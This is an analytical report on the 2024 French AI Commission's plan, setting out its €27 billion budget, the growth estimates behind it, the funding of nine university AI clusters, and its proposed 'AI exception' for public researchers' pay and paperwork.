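# The 2024 French AI Commission report and public funding for AI research

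## The commission, its plan and its critics

On 13 March 2024 the AI Commission, a group of fifteen experts that the government had set up six months earlier, gave the French president, Emmanuel Macron, a plan for artificial intelligence. Its chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure in Paris. The commission's report, *IA : notre ambition pour la France*, makes 25 recommendations and puts the cost at €27 billion over five years, most of which would go to industry and public services. For public research, the commission wanted at least twice the funding, more computing power, and an "AI exception" to free researchers from administrative rules and raise their pay.

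### The strategy before 2024

France already had an AI policy. In March 2018 the mathematician Cédric Villani, then a member of parliament, delivered a report on the subject, and Macron announced a national AI strategy the same month. Its aims were to support research and higher education, open up data, help the industries that AI would change most, and set ethical rules. In practice its first phase, from 2018 to 2022, was mainly a research policy.

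The Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives the fullest account of what that phase cost. The Cour, France's national audit court, is independent of the government and sends its provisional findings to the administrations concerned before publishing. Its report distinguishes money the state programmes, or sets aside in a budget, from money it commits, or legally promises to a recipient, and money it finally pays. For the first phase the state programmed €1,527 million and committed €1,272 million. Research received €588 million of the commitments, or 46%, compared with the €445 million first planned. Defence and security received €366 million, public administration and data €204 million, and support for the wider economy €114 million. Higher education below the doctorate was supposed to receive €128 million but received nothing. All these figures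 are approximate, because officials had great difficulty reconstructing their own accounts for the Cour.

Inria, the national institute for research in computer science and automation, has coordinated the research part of the strategy since June 2019. The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR) runs competitive calls for research funding. It convenes an international jury, proposes a list of winners to the prime minister, signs the contracts and pays out the money. France 2030, a €54 billion investment plan that Macron announced in October 2021, became the main source of funds for the strategy's second phase.

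The state used the €588 million to finance, among other things, four interdisciplinary "3IA" institutes (in Paris, Grenoble, Toulouse and on the Côte d'Azur) with some 150 research chairs between them, 43 chairs elsewhere, about 300 doctoral contracts and a public supercomputer. The Cour des comptes credits the priority given to research with keeping France from falling behind, but is less satisfied with the method, a series of time-limited calls that risked scattering the effort. A jury selected the 3IA institutes in April 2019, but they did not really get under way until 2021.

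So the commission was asking the state to expand an existing policy. Part of this expansion had already begun: the call that would produce nine university-led AI clusters was open while the commission was writing its report.

### Who sat on the commission

On 19 September 2023 the government asked the commission to help put France at the front of the "AI revolution", with proposals that were operational, realistic and ambitious. The commission had thirteen members besides its two chairs. They included Yann Le Cun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, the Paris company that builds large language models; and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had become an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it. Joëlle Barral came from Google DeepMind and Bernard Charlès from the software company Dassault Systèmes. Isabelle Ryl and Gaël Varoquaux came from Inria, a public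 research institute, and Franca Salis-Madinier from the CFDT, a trade union.

Fifteen rapporteurs assisted the members of the French Artificial Intelligence Commission. According to the English edition of the commission's report, *AI* (2024), the members held 23 plenary sessions and heard some 600 experts and interested parties. They also collected 6,917 replies through Agora, a government consultation app, and warn that respondents do not fully represent the population. The members gave the text their "general approval" and say it represents a "majority consensus". Some members may therefore have disagreed with particular points, but the pages on method do not record who disagreed with what.

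### The growth argument

Aghion and Bouverot took their case to parliament on 26 March 2024. The shortest version of their argument is in the record of that hearing, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024), published by OPECST, the parliamentary office that assesses scientific and technological choices. They argued that the state should pay for some AI investment, based on three premises that are not equally strong: AI will add a great deal to national income, France invests about a third of what the United States does relative to the size of its economy, and the benefits of such investment spread well beyond whoever pays for it.

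The income figure, €250–420 billion of extra GDP in 2034, rests on historical analogy. Electrification raised productivity growth by about 1.3 percentage points a year in 1920s Europe, and digital technology raised it by about 0.8 points a year in the United States in the late 1990s and early 2000s. The commission assumed that AI would have a similar effect in France for ten years, on top of an expected growth rate of 1.35%. With a GDP of around €2.8 trillion, an extra 0.8 points a year for a decade gives about €260 billion and 1.3 points gives about €435 billion, roughly matching the commission's range. Once every firm has adopted AI, growth returns to its old rate, but from a higher level of GDP. A permanent increase in growth would require AI to speed up the production of new ideas as well. The commission calls the size of that effect impossible to quantify and leaves it out of the estimate.

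Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far lower number in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied instead of drawing a parallel. Take the share of tasks in the American economy that AI could affect, roughly a fifth. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Suppose that costs on those tasks fall by 14.4%. Then total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by

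0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66%, and that is for the whole decade. Carried over to France it would be worth some €20 billion, less than a tenth of the commission's lower figure.

Aghion and Simon Bunel, one of the commission's rapporteurs, replied in *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024). They kept Acemoglu's formula but took the inputs from other studies of how many tasks AI can affect and how much it saves on each. Their estimates ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 extra points of productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. Acemoglu's estimate is at the very bottom of that range. This is a good answer to anyone who treats his 0.66% as settled, since it shows how much the result depends on the inputs. It is a weaker defence of the commission's own numbers, because the median is below the 0.8 points behind the €250 billion, and the top of the range is nearly eighteen times the bottom,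 which is too wide to be very informative.

Productivity gains from electricity took some twenty years to appear. The commission expected generative AI to be quicker because firms can deploy it without rebuilding their factories. By November 2025, however, the Cour des comptes had reported that AI's spread through the French economy had not accelerated as hoped, and that the state had offered only very modest help to firms that wanted to adopt it. The eventual gain remains uncertain, but 2034 now looks early for it.

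An estimate of AI's overall effect, such as the €250–420 billion, also cannot show what the state would get for its €27 billion. That figure compares a France that uses AI with one that does not, and hardly anyone expects France to go without AI. The commission writes that keeping AI out would take North Korean-style controls, and that the country should not wait for European tools before using what is available. The plan's benefit is the difference between France with the plan and France without it, which the commission does not estimate.

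The comparison with the United States covers venture capital, the money that investors put into young and risky companies. In 2022, venture capital investment in AI was $2.8 billion in France and $56.8 billion in the United States. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission estimates that a French effort on the American scale would be $8.4–10 billion a year, so it calls French investment "at least three times too low". This scaling implies that the American economy is about six or seven times the size of the French one, which is roughly right after adjusting for differences in prices. At market exchange rates the ratio was about nine, which reduces the shortfall to a factor of a little over two. Either way, the shortfall is in venture capital, not public research. When the senator David Ros asked at the hearing for separate public and private figures, Bouverot answered that France lagged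 on both and gave the French public total, about €3 billion over eight years, but no American figure to compare it with.

The remaining argument, spillovers, is the most important one for research. A firm that pays for a discovery cannot keep all of the benefit, because competitors copy it and departing employees take what they know with them. Firms therefore invest less than would be good for the country as a whole, and public money can make up the difference. Economists of most persuasions accept this argument, and it applies best to basic research, where copying is easiest and profits are furthest away. But ideas also cross borders, and if France can benefit from American discoveries for free, it may have less reason to pay for its own.

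The commission answers that countries that master a technology gain more from it than countries that buy it. It points out that industries producing digital technology, or using it heavily, account for almost all of the growth gap between France and the United States from 1997 to 2006. But this evidence groups producers with heavy users, and a country can use a technology heavily without having invented it. The better reply is probably the one in the commission's chapter on talent: public laboratories train the engineers and researchers whom companies then hire, and that benefit is easier to keep at home than a published result.

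### Where the €27 billion would go

The commission presents its plan as about €5 billion a year, or 0.3% of public spending, but the plan's 25 lines add up to €27,401 million over five years, or nearly €5.5 billion a year. Aghion told parliament that the state would not have to cut anything, only choose what should grow faster, because public spending was already due to grow by more than €200 billion over the same five years. He and Bouverot put earlier public investment at €3 billion over eight years, so €5 billion a year would be about thirteen times the previous annual rate.

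The table gives the costs that the French Artificial Intelligence Commission attached to its recommendations, largest first, with the smallest lines grouped.

| No. | Purpose | € million over five years | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 13 | European semiconductors for AI | 7,700 | 28.1% |
| 9 | Digital capacity of public services | 5,500 | 20.1% |
| 12 | Investment in digital companies and business transformation | 3,600 | 13.1% |
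| 10 | Health data and care | 3,000 | 10.9% |
| 20 | Use of AI across the economy | 2,600 | 9.5% |
| 6 | AI in higher and secondary education | 1,200 | 4.4% |
| 19 | AI exception in public research | 1,025 | 3.7% |
| 11 | AI tools in state schools | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 14 | Computing power | 1,000 | 3.6% |
| 22 | Global governance of AI | 300 | 1.1% |
| 7 | Continuing vocational training | 200 | 0.7% |
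| 5 | Environmental transparency and low-impact models | 100 | 0.4% |
| 24 | Evaluation of AI systems | 15 | 0.1% |
| – | Eight smaller lines | 161 | 0.6% |
| – | Four recommendations costed at zero | 0 | 0% |
| | **Total** | **27,401** | **100%** |

The research funding is easy to miss in the English edition because the cost table mislabels it. The table prints the title of recommendation 18, on attracting foreign talent, beside both 18 and 19, so talent appears to get €1,025 million. According to the body of the text, that sum is for recommendation 19, the AI exception, and talent gets €10 million.

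The 3.7% for research is small for a plan that people remember partly for its promises to researchers. Semiconductors would get seven and a half times as much. Other budget lines include some research money, and the commission also recommends continued support for public research in its semiconductor chapter. But in the commission's chart, awareness, training and research together make up 9% of the plan, compared with 45% for technological and industrial investment.

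### The objections

Critics responded with a counter-report, *IA : nos craintes pour la France* ("our fears for France"), a play on the title of the commission's report. They accuse the commission of dismissing expert warnings about severe risks without giving an argument.

In section 1.2, the commission asks whether we should be afraid of AI and answers that we should not, though we should be vigilant: "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity." It mentions a declaration of spring 2023 in which experts ranked the risk of human extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear conflict. The footnote wrongly cites an open letter of March 2023 that called for a pause in large AI experiments. The words about extinction come from a one-sentence statement published in May by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The commission responds that people once feared trains and electricity,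 sometimes with reason, and that prospects of an existential threat are "still hypothetical" and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI".

More oddly, Section 1.12 says that France should prepare for machines that surpass humans in many areas, but that this "superiority will not be sudden". It gives no reason for expecting a gradual change. The bad future it describes includes information bubbles, displaced workers and concentrated wealth, but not people losing control of the systems. The critics are therefore mostly right on the narrow charge. Earlier fears proved exaggerated, which is some reason for calm, but this does not rebut the signatories' particular arguments.

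In the commission's defence, it confined its firmest claim to the AI of its day. On biological weapons it did cite evidence, an experiment by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, from which it concluded that AI gave would-be attackers no more help than an online search. That result applies to the models of 2023 and becomes outdated as they do. The commission also concluded, as many of its critics would, that France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and that a World AI Organization should set binding standards. Its budget is harder to defend, because evaluation gets €15 million over five years, or €3 million a year, while the plan as a whole spends more than €3 million a day.

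The other complaint concerns the members' commercial interests. The government appointed them in a personal capacity, for their expertise, and in 2024 much of that expertise was in companies. A commission without anyone who had trained a large model would also have drawn complaints. The report does not read like advocacy for big technology firms, since it recommends tougher competition policy against dominant companies and says developers should disclose what copyrighted material they train on, which few of them welcome.

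The complaint is stronger for open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Meta and Mistral had both released such models, and each had a senior figure on the commission. The French Artificial Intelligence Commission concluded that open models pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones, and recommended that France support them. It conceded that they cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70% and make it easier to create non-consensual images, but argued that restricting new models would not reduce the risk because existing ones can already do these things. That argument holds for existing abilities but not for those that the next model might be the first to have, and the disagreement over open release is mostly about the latter. None of this shows that anyone argued in bad faith, and the same suspicion could apply to the two members from Inria, since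 the commission also asked for more public research money.

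## Doubling public research money, and the nine clusters

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission made its fullest request for research money in one sentence at the end of a passage on researchers' working conditions. It wrote that "it is essential to at least double funding for public research in AI" so that France can join the world's top five in production and publication. In the executive summary, the list of six main lines of action includes a doubling of public AI research resources, without qualification, under the AI exception. Later in the summary, the commission wrote only that the measures in the exception "could go hand in hand with" a doubling, partly through the 3IA institutes and what it called the "imminent AI clusters".

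None of these passages gives the amount to be doubled or a deadline. The 25 recommendations do not mention the doubling either. Recommendation 19, printed just below the sentence, mentions only the AI exception, so a government could accept all 25 without committing to double the funding.

### Double what?

The only figure nearby is the cost of recommendation 19, €1,025 million over five years, or €205 million a year, which the commission does not break down. This sum presumably covers higher pay for researchers. It probably covers the doubling too, since the summary lists the doubling under the AI exception and no other line in the plan obviously covers it.

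Whether €1,025 million would be enough to double public research money depends on the starting point. Two figures from the Cour des comptes could serve: the €588 million that the state committed to AI research in 2018–2022, and the €688 million that it programmed for AI research and higher education in 2023–2025. The second figure includes €200 million for "Compétences et métiers d'avenir", a scheme that adapts courses to the skills employers want, so a third possible starting point is the €488 million that remains without it.

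| Baseline | € million a year | Extra cost of doubling it for five years (€ million) | Left over from €1,025 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Research, committed 2018–2022 | 118 | 588 | 437 |
| Research and higher education, programmed 2023–2025 | 229 | 1,147 | −122 |
| The same, without the skills scheme | 163 | 813 | 212 |

Assuming the commission's €1,025 million comes on top of existing money, it would cover a doubling of public research funding on two of the three baselines, with something left for salaries, and fall a little short on the third. If it were the new total, €205 million a year would be less than the state had already planned for 2023–2025.

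The sums in the table are not strictly comparable. The first is money committed and the others are money programmed, which has exceeded the money committed over the strategy as a whole. The first also includes computing equipment, whereas the 2023–2025 accounts list the public supercomputer under generative AI. More than half of the €688 million is for the clusters, whose grants last five years, so dividing the total by three overstates the annual rate.

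A bigger difficulty is that none of these baselines includes the ordinary salaries of permanent researchers. The Cour counts more than 4,000 AI researchers in France. If, for illustration, half of them were on the public payroll at €80,000 a year each, they would cost €160 million a year, more than the strategy committed annually to research in its first phase. Doubling both these salaries and the strategy's research funding for five years would take about €1.4 billion. The ANR has also funded 720 AI projects through its open calls since 2018, for €340 million, which is also outside the strategy.

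In April 2023 the Cour asked the finance ministry for one budget document covering the whole of AI policy. By November 2025 the ministry had a document that tracks the strategy within France 2030, but none that adds up all public spending on AI. The state will not be able to show that it has doubled spending on "public research in AI", because nobody can say what that spending was in March 2024.

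### The top five

The goal of the doubling is almost as hard to check. The Cour cites a Stanford ranking of research, training and infrastructure combined, in which France rose from fifth in the world in 2021 to third in 2023, so it was already in the top five before the commission reported. In another ranking, the Global AI Index, France rose from thirteenth in September 2024 to fifth a year later. New public research money can hardly explain that rise, because the state had paid out very little of it by then.

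Both are composite rankings, whereas the commission's target was about output and publications. *France 2030* (2026) reports that France is among the top five countries for publications in three of 64 critical technologies, compared with 27 for Germany and 36 for the United Kingdom. The report is by the Comité de surveillance des investissements d'avenir, an independent committee of members of parliament and outside experts that evaluates the investment plan. Its list goes well beyond AI, so it does not show where France stands in this field, but it weakens the case that the optimistic rankings reflect a general French strength in research. A country's rank also depends on what other countries spend, and the commission did not estimate how many places France would gain by doubling public research funding.

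### A call older than the commission

The plan for the clusters predates the commission, although they are the part of this programme that people most easily credit to it. The government first announced them in November 2021. According to *IA Cluster*, ANR's record of the selection, the agency published the call on 15 June 2023, three months before the commission existed. It ran one round for the four existing 3IA institutes, which went straight to full proposals, and another for everyone else.

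The newcomers submitted 16 letters of intent in July 2023, 14 of them admissible, and eight full proposals in November. By 19 December the international panel had recommended all four 3IA institutes, after asking two of them to scale down their projects. In January 2024 it heard the eight newcomers, recommended three, rejected three and asked two to resize their projects. Seven of the eventual nine winners therefore had the panel's approval two months before the commission reported.

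After the budget shrank, the state opened an extra round of review on 5 March 2024 that was not part of the original procedure. It asked the remaining candidates to rework their plans for less money and a shorter period. Eight days later, the commission gave Macron a report calling for at least twice as much public money for research. The candidates replied on 11 April, the last recommendations came on 23 April, and Macron announced the winners on 21 May. The prime minister signed the decision on 4 November.

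There is no sign that the commission influenced the amounts, although it could have, since the review was still open when it reported. The state awarded the same total it had settled on before the report.

### The panel and the awards

The panel had sixteen members and was chaired by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence technology company Helsing. The other members came from universities in France and six other countries, and from companies and research organisations. Three members read each proposal and reported on it independently. The panel then sent each team eight questions, four of which were the same for every team, and questioned the team at a 75-minute hearing. Members graded the projects A, B or C on nine criteria, from research and training to finances and environmental impact, and voted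 unanimously on each list of recommendations.

The cut-down versions of the seven projects already approved got a lighter review, in which a committee of state officials and the panel's chairs looked at the revised papers without a new hearing. The full panel therefore judged these projects only as seven-year plans, and it was mainly civil servants who approved the five-year plans that the state funded. In its account, ANR does not explain how the state set the individual amounts, which range from €20 million to €75 million.

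The awards below come from the government press release *L'IA comme un accélérateur et un différentiateur d'innovation* (France 2030, 2024). The other columns come from the Cour des comptes.

| Cluster | Lead institution | Award (€ million) | Private co-financing | Main fields of application |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| PRAIRIE-PSAI | Université Paris Sciences et Lettres | 75 | 33% | Health, society, digital humanities |
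| MIAI Cluster | Université Grenoble Alpes | 70 | 36% | Systems, energy, industry |
| Hi! PARIS Cluster 2030 | Institut Polytechnique de Paris | 70 | 43% | Economics, business, engineering |
| PostGenAI@Paris | Sorbonne Université | 35 | 42% | Law and ethics, biosciences, health |
| ENACT | Université de Lorraine | 30 | 48% | Human–AI interaction, materials, health |
| DATAIA | Université Paris-Saclay | 20 | 220% | Physics, cancer |
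| ANITI | Université de Toulouse | 20 | 20% | Aeronautics, transport |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur 2030 | Université Côte d'Azur | 20 | 222% | Health, environment |
| SequoIA | Université de Rennes | 20 | 45% | Cybersecurity, environment |
| **Total** | | **360** | | |

Three clusters share 60% of the money, and the four in the Paris region have €200 million between them. The call required private partners to contribute at least 20%. If the percentages are shares of the state's award, as the two figures above 200% imply, companies planned to contribute about €210 million. That is a good result, but over two-fifths of it would come from the partners of DATAIA and Côte d'Azur, two clusters that together received only €40 million from the state.

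The largest award went to PRAIRIE-PSAI in Paris. Its leader, Isabelle Ryl, sat on the AI Commission, but the commission had no role in the selection, and the panel had recommended PRAIRIE by December 2023. ANR also checked the interests of every panel member, the two chairs and its own staff. Anyone with a conflict could not see the file and had to leave the room while the others discussed it.

The panel needed such a rule because one member was a vice-president of the University of Strasbourg, a partner in ENACT, and another worked for Thales, which co-finances two of the winners. ANR describes the rule but does not list who stepped out and when, so outsiders cannot check how it was applied. Ryl's place on the commission matters more for its advice than for the award. The commission recommended more money for clusters while its members included the head of a future cluster, so a reader can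 reasonably give that recommendation slightly less weight.

### What the cut did

ANR and the Cour des comptes disagree about the original budget. ANR gives €500 million over seven years, the Cour €450 million. Both agree on the outcome, €360 million over five. The total therefore fell by 28% or by 20%, but the annual rate hardly suffered:

500 ÷ 7 ≈ €71 million a year, or 450 ÷ 7 ≈ €64 million a year, against 360 ÷ 5 = €72 million a year

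The clusters lost two years of funding, though the state neither cut nor doubled the amount they received per year. The shorter term is a real loss for a laboratory deciding whether to open a degree course or hire a team. The Cour had already complained in 2023 that the 3IA institutes' four-year grants were too short compared with those of similar German centres. It found that the renegotiation disrupted the selection and made the projects narrower and less ambitious.

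The Cour attributes the March review to transfers of money between France 2030 programmes in 2023 and to the need to fund generative AI, which the strategy's planners had not foreseen in 2021. The clusters were among the programmes that lost money as a result. The Cour does not attribute the review to the government decree of 21 February 2024, which cancelled €10 billion of state spending for the year, about €900 million of it in research and higher education. But the decree does show how far the government was from doubling research budgets in the weeks before the commission reported.

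In its May press release, the government listed the clusters under "massive new investments", although the funding was not new and was smaller than originally planned. The release also gives €560 million for AI research and training, which matches the clusters' €360 million plus the €200 million skills scheme, and "nearly €2.5 billion" of France 2030 money for AI in general. The Cour, which counts only the strategy itself, finds €1,055 million for its whole second phase, while a wider official count reached €3.4 billion committed to AI across France 2030 by the end of 2024. Because these totals cover different things, comparing one with another can show a doubling that comes from the change in definition.

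### Money paid and people trained

By 30 June 2025, less than eight months after the prime minister's decision, ANR had paid the clusters €61 million of their €360 million, or 17%. This was ahead of an even pace over five years, which would have given them about €47 million by then. The delay came earlier, in the three years between the first announcement and the first legal commitment. The Cour blames the complicated governance of France 2030 and a habit of waiting to confirm decisions at annual events such as the Paris technology fair VivaTech, though it accepts that some of the time went on careful review of the projects. Bridging funds kept the 3IA institutes running in the meantime.

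Much of the state's funding for the clusters is for teaching. The clusters' institutions trained 39,200 people in AI in 2023 and are supposed to train 101,600 a year by 2030. Bachelor's graduates would rise from 9,000 to 34,000, master's graduates from 21,000 to 45,000, and people in continuing education from 7,000 to 19,000. Doctorates, the level closest to research, would rise from 2,200 to 3,600, an increase of 64%, compared with 159% for the total.

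If the five years of funding run from the prime minister's decision, they end in late 2029, just before the target year. The grants mostly pay for temporary staff, and the Cour doubts that competitive calls can sustain degree courses that need permanent teachers. ANR's evaluation schedule sets the first measurement of results for 2026.

Research in the narrower sense has its own programme, the PEPR IA (a "priority research programme and equipment"), run jointly by Inria and two other national research bodies, the CNRS and the CEA. Its €73 million funds nine projects involving more than 50 teams. The projects cover AI that uses little energy or runs inside devices, trustworthy and distributed AI, and the mathematical foundations of the field. By June 2025, ANR had paid out €25 million, and the programme had involved 150 researchers, recruited 150 doctoral students and published nearly 90 papers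 at conferences, two-thirds of them leading ones.

That is a respectable start, but one large machine-learning conference now accepts several thousand papers a year, so a programme of this size will not raise France's publication ranking much. Its planners consulted widely from late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but did not make generative AI a priority. They can hardly be blamed much for that, but when funding takes two years to arrive, such omissions are hard to correct.

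From January 2023 to June 2025 the state committed €525 million to AI research and higher education, or €210 million a year, nearly 80% more than the €118 million a year of the first phase. But €360 million of this is the clusters' five-year grant, which was committed all at once. Spreading the grant over its five years reduces the annual figure to about €138 million, an increase of 17%, and even this includes training money that the first phase did not have. The lower figure is the better guide to what laboratories can spend. By either measure, nearly all of the increase comes from programmes that the state had announced before the commission met.

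### A third phase with little new money

Research received most of a budget that was smaller than promised. In November 2021 the government promised €1.5 billion of state money for the strategy's second phase. It budgeted €1,055 million, of which it had committed €830 million and paid €289 million by June 2025. The phase's official aim was to spread AI through the economy, but research and higher education received 65% of the budget, while help for firms adopting AI received 1%.

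The commission wanted a new strategy by the end of June 2024. The government announced the third phase on 6 February 2025, seven months late. Part of the delay was probably due to the election Macron called in June 2024 and the two changes of prime minister that followed. The new phase has four priorities: computing infrastructure, talent, wider use of AI and trustworthy AI.

The Cour gives amounts for several third-phase measures, including €100 million for "Pionniers de l'IA", €100 million for cloud services, €70 million for computing, €40 million for research chairs and €25 million for chips and related software. These five total €335 million, of which €210 million had already appeared in earlier plans. The research chairs, for instance, are a second-phase measure that the state never funded. The main new item, Pionniers de l'IA, supports joint public and private projects intended for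 industrial use. Its second batch of 28 winners came in June 2026, according to France 2030's *28 nouveaux lauréats de l'Appel à projets « Pionniers de l'IA »* (2026).

The Cour found that the state committed about €250 million a year to the strategy in 2018–2022, against a planned €310 million, and €280 million a year in 2023–2025, against a planned €520 million. The funding announced for the third phase was far below either level. The Cour warned against treating the work on research as finished. It also wanted the state to stop funding research through one call after another and to write multi-year support into its contracts with universities and research bodies. This proposal is better aimed than the commission's, because a doubling delivered through another five-year call would reproduce most of the problems that the Cour found in the first two phases.

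The Cour also asked for a permanent AI secretariat under the prime minister by the end of 2025. The existing post of national AI coordinator was vacant for eight months, from July 2025 to March 2026, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a July 2026 written question to the government by the opposition deputy Antoine Valentin. He credits this finding to the Cour, but its report came out in November 2025, so it cannot be the source for the whole period.

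On 16 June 2026 the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, promised an extra €655 million for AI under France 2030. Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026) quotes him listing its purposes as infrastructure, computing, research, companies and industrial sectors, without saying how much each would get. Doubling even the lowest baseline, the research commitments of 2018–2022, would cost €588 million over five years, so research would need 90% of the new money.

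The 2027 finance bill, presented on 1 October 2026, has no article on AI, and Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, could not clearly find the €655 million in it. The government could still keep its promise without a new budget line by using France 2030 money, since about a quarter of that programme's €54 billion was uncommitted. This would increase funding for AI but not total funding for French research and innovation.

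Most recently, on 2 December 2026, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in "sovereign" AI.

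## The "AI exception" and the recruitment of researchers

Besides more money, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission wanted public AI researchers to work under lighter rules than their colleagues in other fields. Its recommendation 19 proposes an "AI exception", an experiment aimed at "zero hindrance for researchers". Administrations would commit to answering researchers' requests within a set time, and an indicator would track how simple administrative procedures were. Researchers would also earn more and find it easier to work part-time for a company or another outside organisation.

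The commission does not say how long an administration would have to answer, what would happen if it missed the deadline, or what the indicator would measure. The deadline would be only a target if missing it had no consequence. French law already has a stronger rule for many requests from the public, which treats an administration's silence as consent after two months. The rule does not cover requests that public employees make to their own employer, which include many requests from researchers. Extending it to hiring or outside work would have been a real exception, but the commission does not suggest this.

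### What the law already allowed

Much of what the "AI exception" would allow was already legal. According to the commission, laws passed after Villani's 2018 report, in particular the 2019 law on business growth and the 2020 research programming law, made it easier for institutions to hire researchers on fixed-term or permanent contracts, at better pay than the state's usual terms, and gave institutions more freedom over bonuses. The laws also made it simpler for researchers to declare outside jobs, and let them spend up to half their working time in a company that was developing their work, up from a fifth.

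The AI exception would add few new permissions, and its main benefit would be speed. Researchers told the commission that they almost always find a way to top up their pay, but only through slow and tedious arrangements. Many institutions still require several layers of signatures before a researcher can take a second job, although the law has made this easier. If this diagnosis is right, another law would not help much, because the delay comes from how institutions apply existing laws.

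### Pay, paperwork and departures

The commission bases its argument for the exception on three numbers, for which it gives no source. It says that company salaries are "commonly ten times higher" than public ones, that paperwork takes at least a third of a researcher's time, and that public pay above €80,000 a year should be within reach.

On the official pay scale, a university professor or research director at the top of the highest grade earned about €78,000 a year before tax and bonuses in 2024. The state guaranteed new lecturers and junior researchers at least twice the minimum wage, or about €42,000. The commission's "ten times" would therefore mean salaries of about €780,000 and €420,000. The leading American AI companies paid some researchers that much, but such salaries were uncommon in Paris. The Cour des comptes agrees that private pay makes it hard to attract people to academic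 careers, but does not quantify the gap. The commission's figure probably describes the competition for a few top researchers better than the choice most researchers face.

A salary of €80,000 would therefore change little for a senior professor but nearly double the pay of a newcomer. The commission says, however, that the amount would vary with age and reputation, and it also wants supplements for doctoral students and postdocs. The cost looks manageable. If 2,000 public researchers each received €30,000 more, the state would pay €60 million a year before employer contributions. Over five years, that would come to €300 million, less than a third of the €1,025 million set aside for the exception.

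Such a raise would close little of a tenfold gap, and the commission accepts that public research cannot match companies on pay. It counts on what researchers value in French laboratories, such as good students and academic freedom. The raise would then only have to be large enough to keep people who already want to stay, which is a more modest and believable claim.

If the tenfold gap is real, part-time work would do more for researchers' income than the raise. Someone who kept four days a week in a public laboratory and spent the fifth at a company paying ten times as much would earn

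0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 times the public salary

at no extra cost to the state. The public laboratory would lose a day of that person's work, and the company might gain some influence over what the laboratory studies. The Cour favours movement in both directions between public research and industry, provided that researchers keep their independence.

The claim that researchers spend a third of their time on paperwork matters most. If it is true, paperwork takes up the equivalent of about 670 full-time posts among the same 2,000 researchers, and halving it would free the equivalent of about 330 researchers without hiring anyone.

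The commission's list of burdens includes getting approval to hire, signing contracts with companies, preparing funding bids and setting up courses. Some of this is pure delay, but planning a course is part of a university's job. Researchers write so many bids because the state awards so much of its money through competitions. The multi-year contracts that the Cour wants would have spared the cluster teams from rewriting their proposals, but faster answers from university offices would not have done so.

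The commission's chapter on talent also contains no count of researchers leaving public laboratories. The commission mentions that many young graduates go abroad, especially from engineering schools, and that American companies' AI departments employ many French people. Yet the Cour reports that France has the third-largest number of specialised AI researchers in the world. A country can train many researchers and still lose many of the best, so judging the exception requires knowing how many leave, at what stage of their careers and for what pay. Some departures also benefit France. The commission notes that American laboratories in Paris hired young French researchers who later founded companies in France.

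### Why only AI?

Slow administration also holds back biologists and historians, who often depend on the same offices. If a university promises AI researchers an answer within two weeks but neither hires staff nor drops any steps, it will keep the promise partly by making everyone else wait longer. Research as a whole gains only if the procedure gets shorter, and then there is little reason to limit the shorter procedure to one field.

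The case for treating AI separately is stronger for pay, because companies compete for machine-learning researchers in a way they do not for medievalists. A pay exception would also cause more resentment. French professors of the same grade share a national pay scale, and under the exception two with the same duties could earn quite different amounts because of their subject.

Someone would also have to decide who counts as an AI researcher. The commission interprets the field "broadly", and its boundaries are already hard to define. In July 2026 the official gazette, the Journal officiel (2026), listed that year's junior professor chairs, a route to a permanent post that the 2020 law created for all disciplines. Université Paris Sciences et Lettres had five, four of which mention AI, in connection with economic data, social change, the structure of materials and logistics. If an AI label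 were worth thousands of euros a year, more researchers would describe their work as involving AI.

The commission answers that AI cannot wait for the administrative simplification Macron promised all French research in December 2023, because the timetable is too slow for a field that progresses daily. An experiment would let AI research go first. The French constitution allows experimental rules that depart from the general law, as long as their purpose and duration are limited. But the commission proposes no duration, no list of pilot laboratories and no test of success, unless the simplicity indicator would serve as one. Without these, the experiment could easily become a permanent privilege, or end without anyone learning whether it worked.

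The Cour came close to making the same objection in November 2025, when it advised the state to improve the working conditions of AI researchers and added in brackets that a more general measure might also be desirable. A general measure seems the better way to deal with paperwork.

### Recruiting abroad

Recommendation 18 aims to attract people from other countries. The commission estimates that 3,000 to 5,000 people worldwide could make a significant difference to the growth of AI, and wants France to attract 10–15% of them, or 300 to 750 people. That would be three to five times France's share of world output, which is about 3%. The group includes engineers, company founders and product specialists as well as scientists.

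To find them, the commission proposes an "AI talent attractiveness" mission, modelled on the one France set up to draw financiers from London before Brexit. Its staff would identify people and companies abroad, approach them individually, and help with visas, schools and tax. The commission estimates the cost at €10 million over five years, or €13,000 to €33,000 per recruit. That could cover searching and relocation help, but not salaries. Companies would pay their own recruits, while public laboratories would depend on the higher pay promised under recommendation 19.

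The commission estimates that fewer than 10% of engineers in the Paris region are foreign, compared with 68% in Silicon Valley. It cited American policy as an example to follow, particularly an October 2023 executive order that eased visas for AI specialists. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and cuts to American research budgets soon gave European governments a chance to recruit researchers, which the commission had not foreseen.

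### The state chose chairs

The nearest thing to a government response was AI Faculty France, first announced in May 2024, two months after the commission reported. According to the Cour, the state planned to spend €40 million on research chairs linked to the clusters, on condition that the institutions created permanent posts. This condition makes up for the clusters' reliance on temporary staff, but it is expensive for universities. The state covers a few years of research costs, while the university takes on a salary for a whole career. A university with no new money has to take the post from another department, which again puts AI in conflict with other fields.

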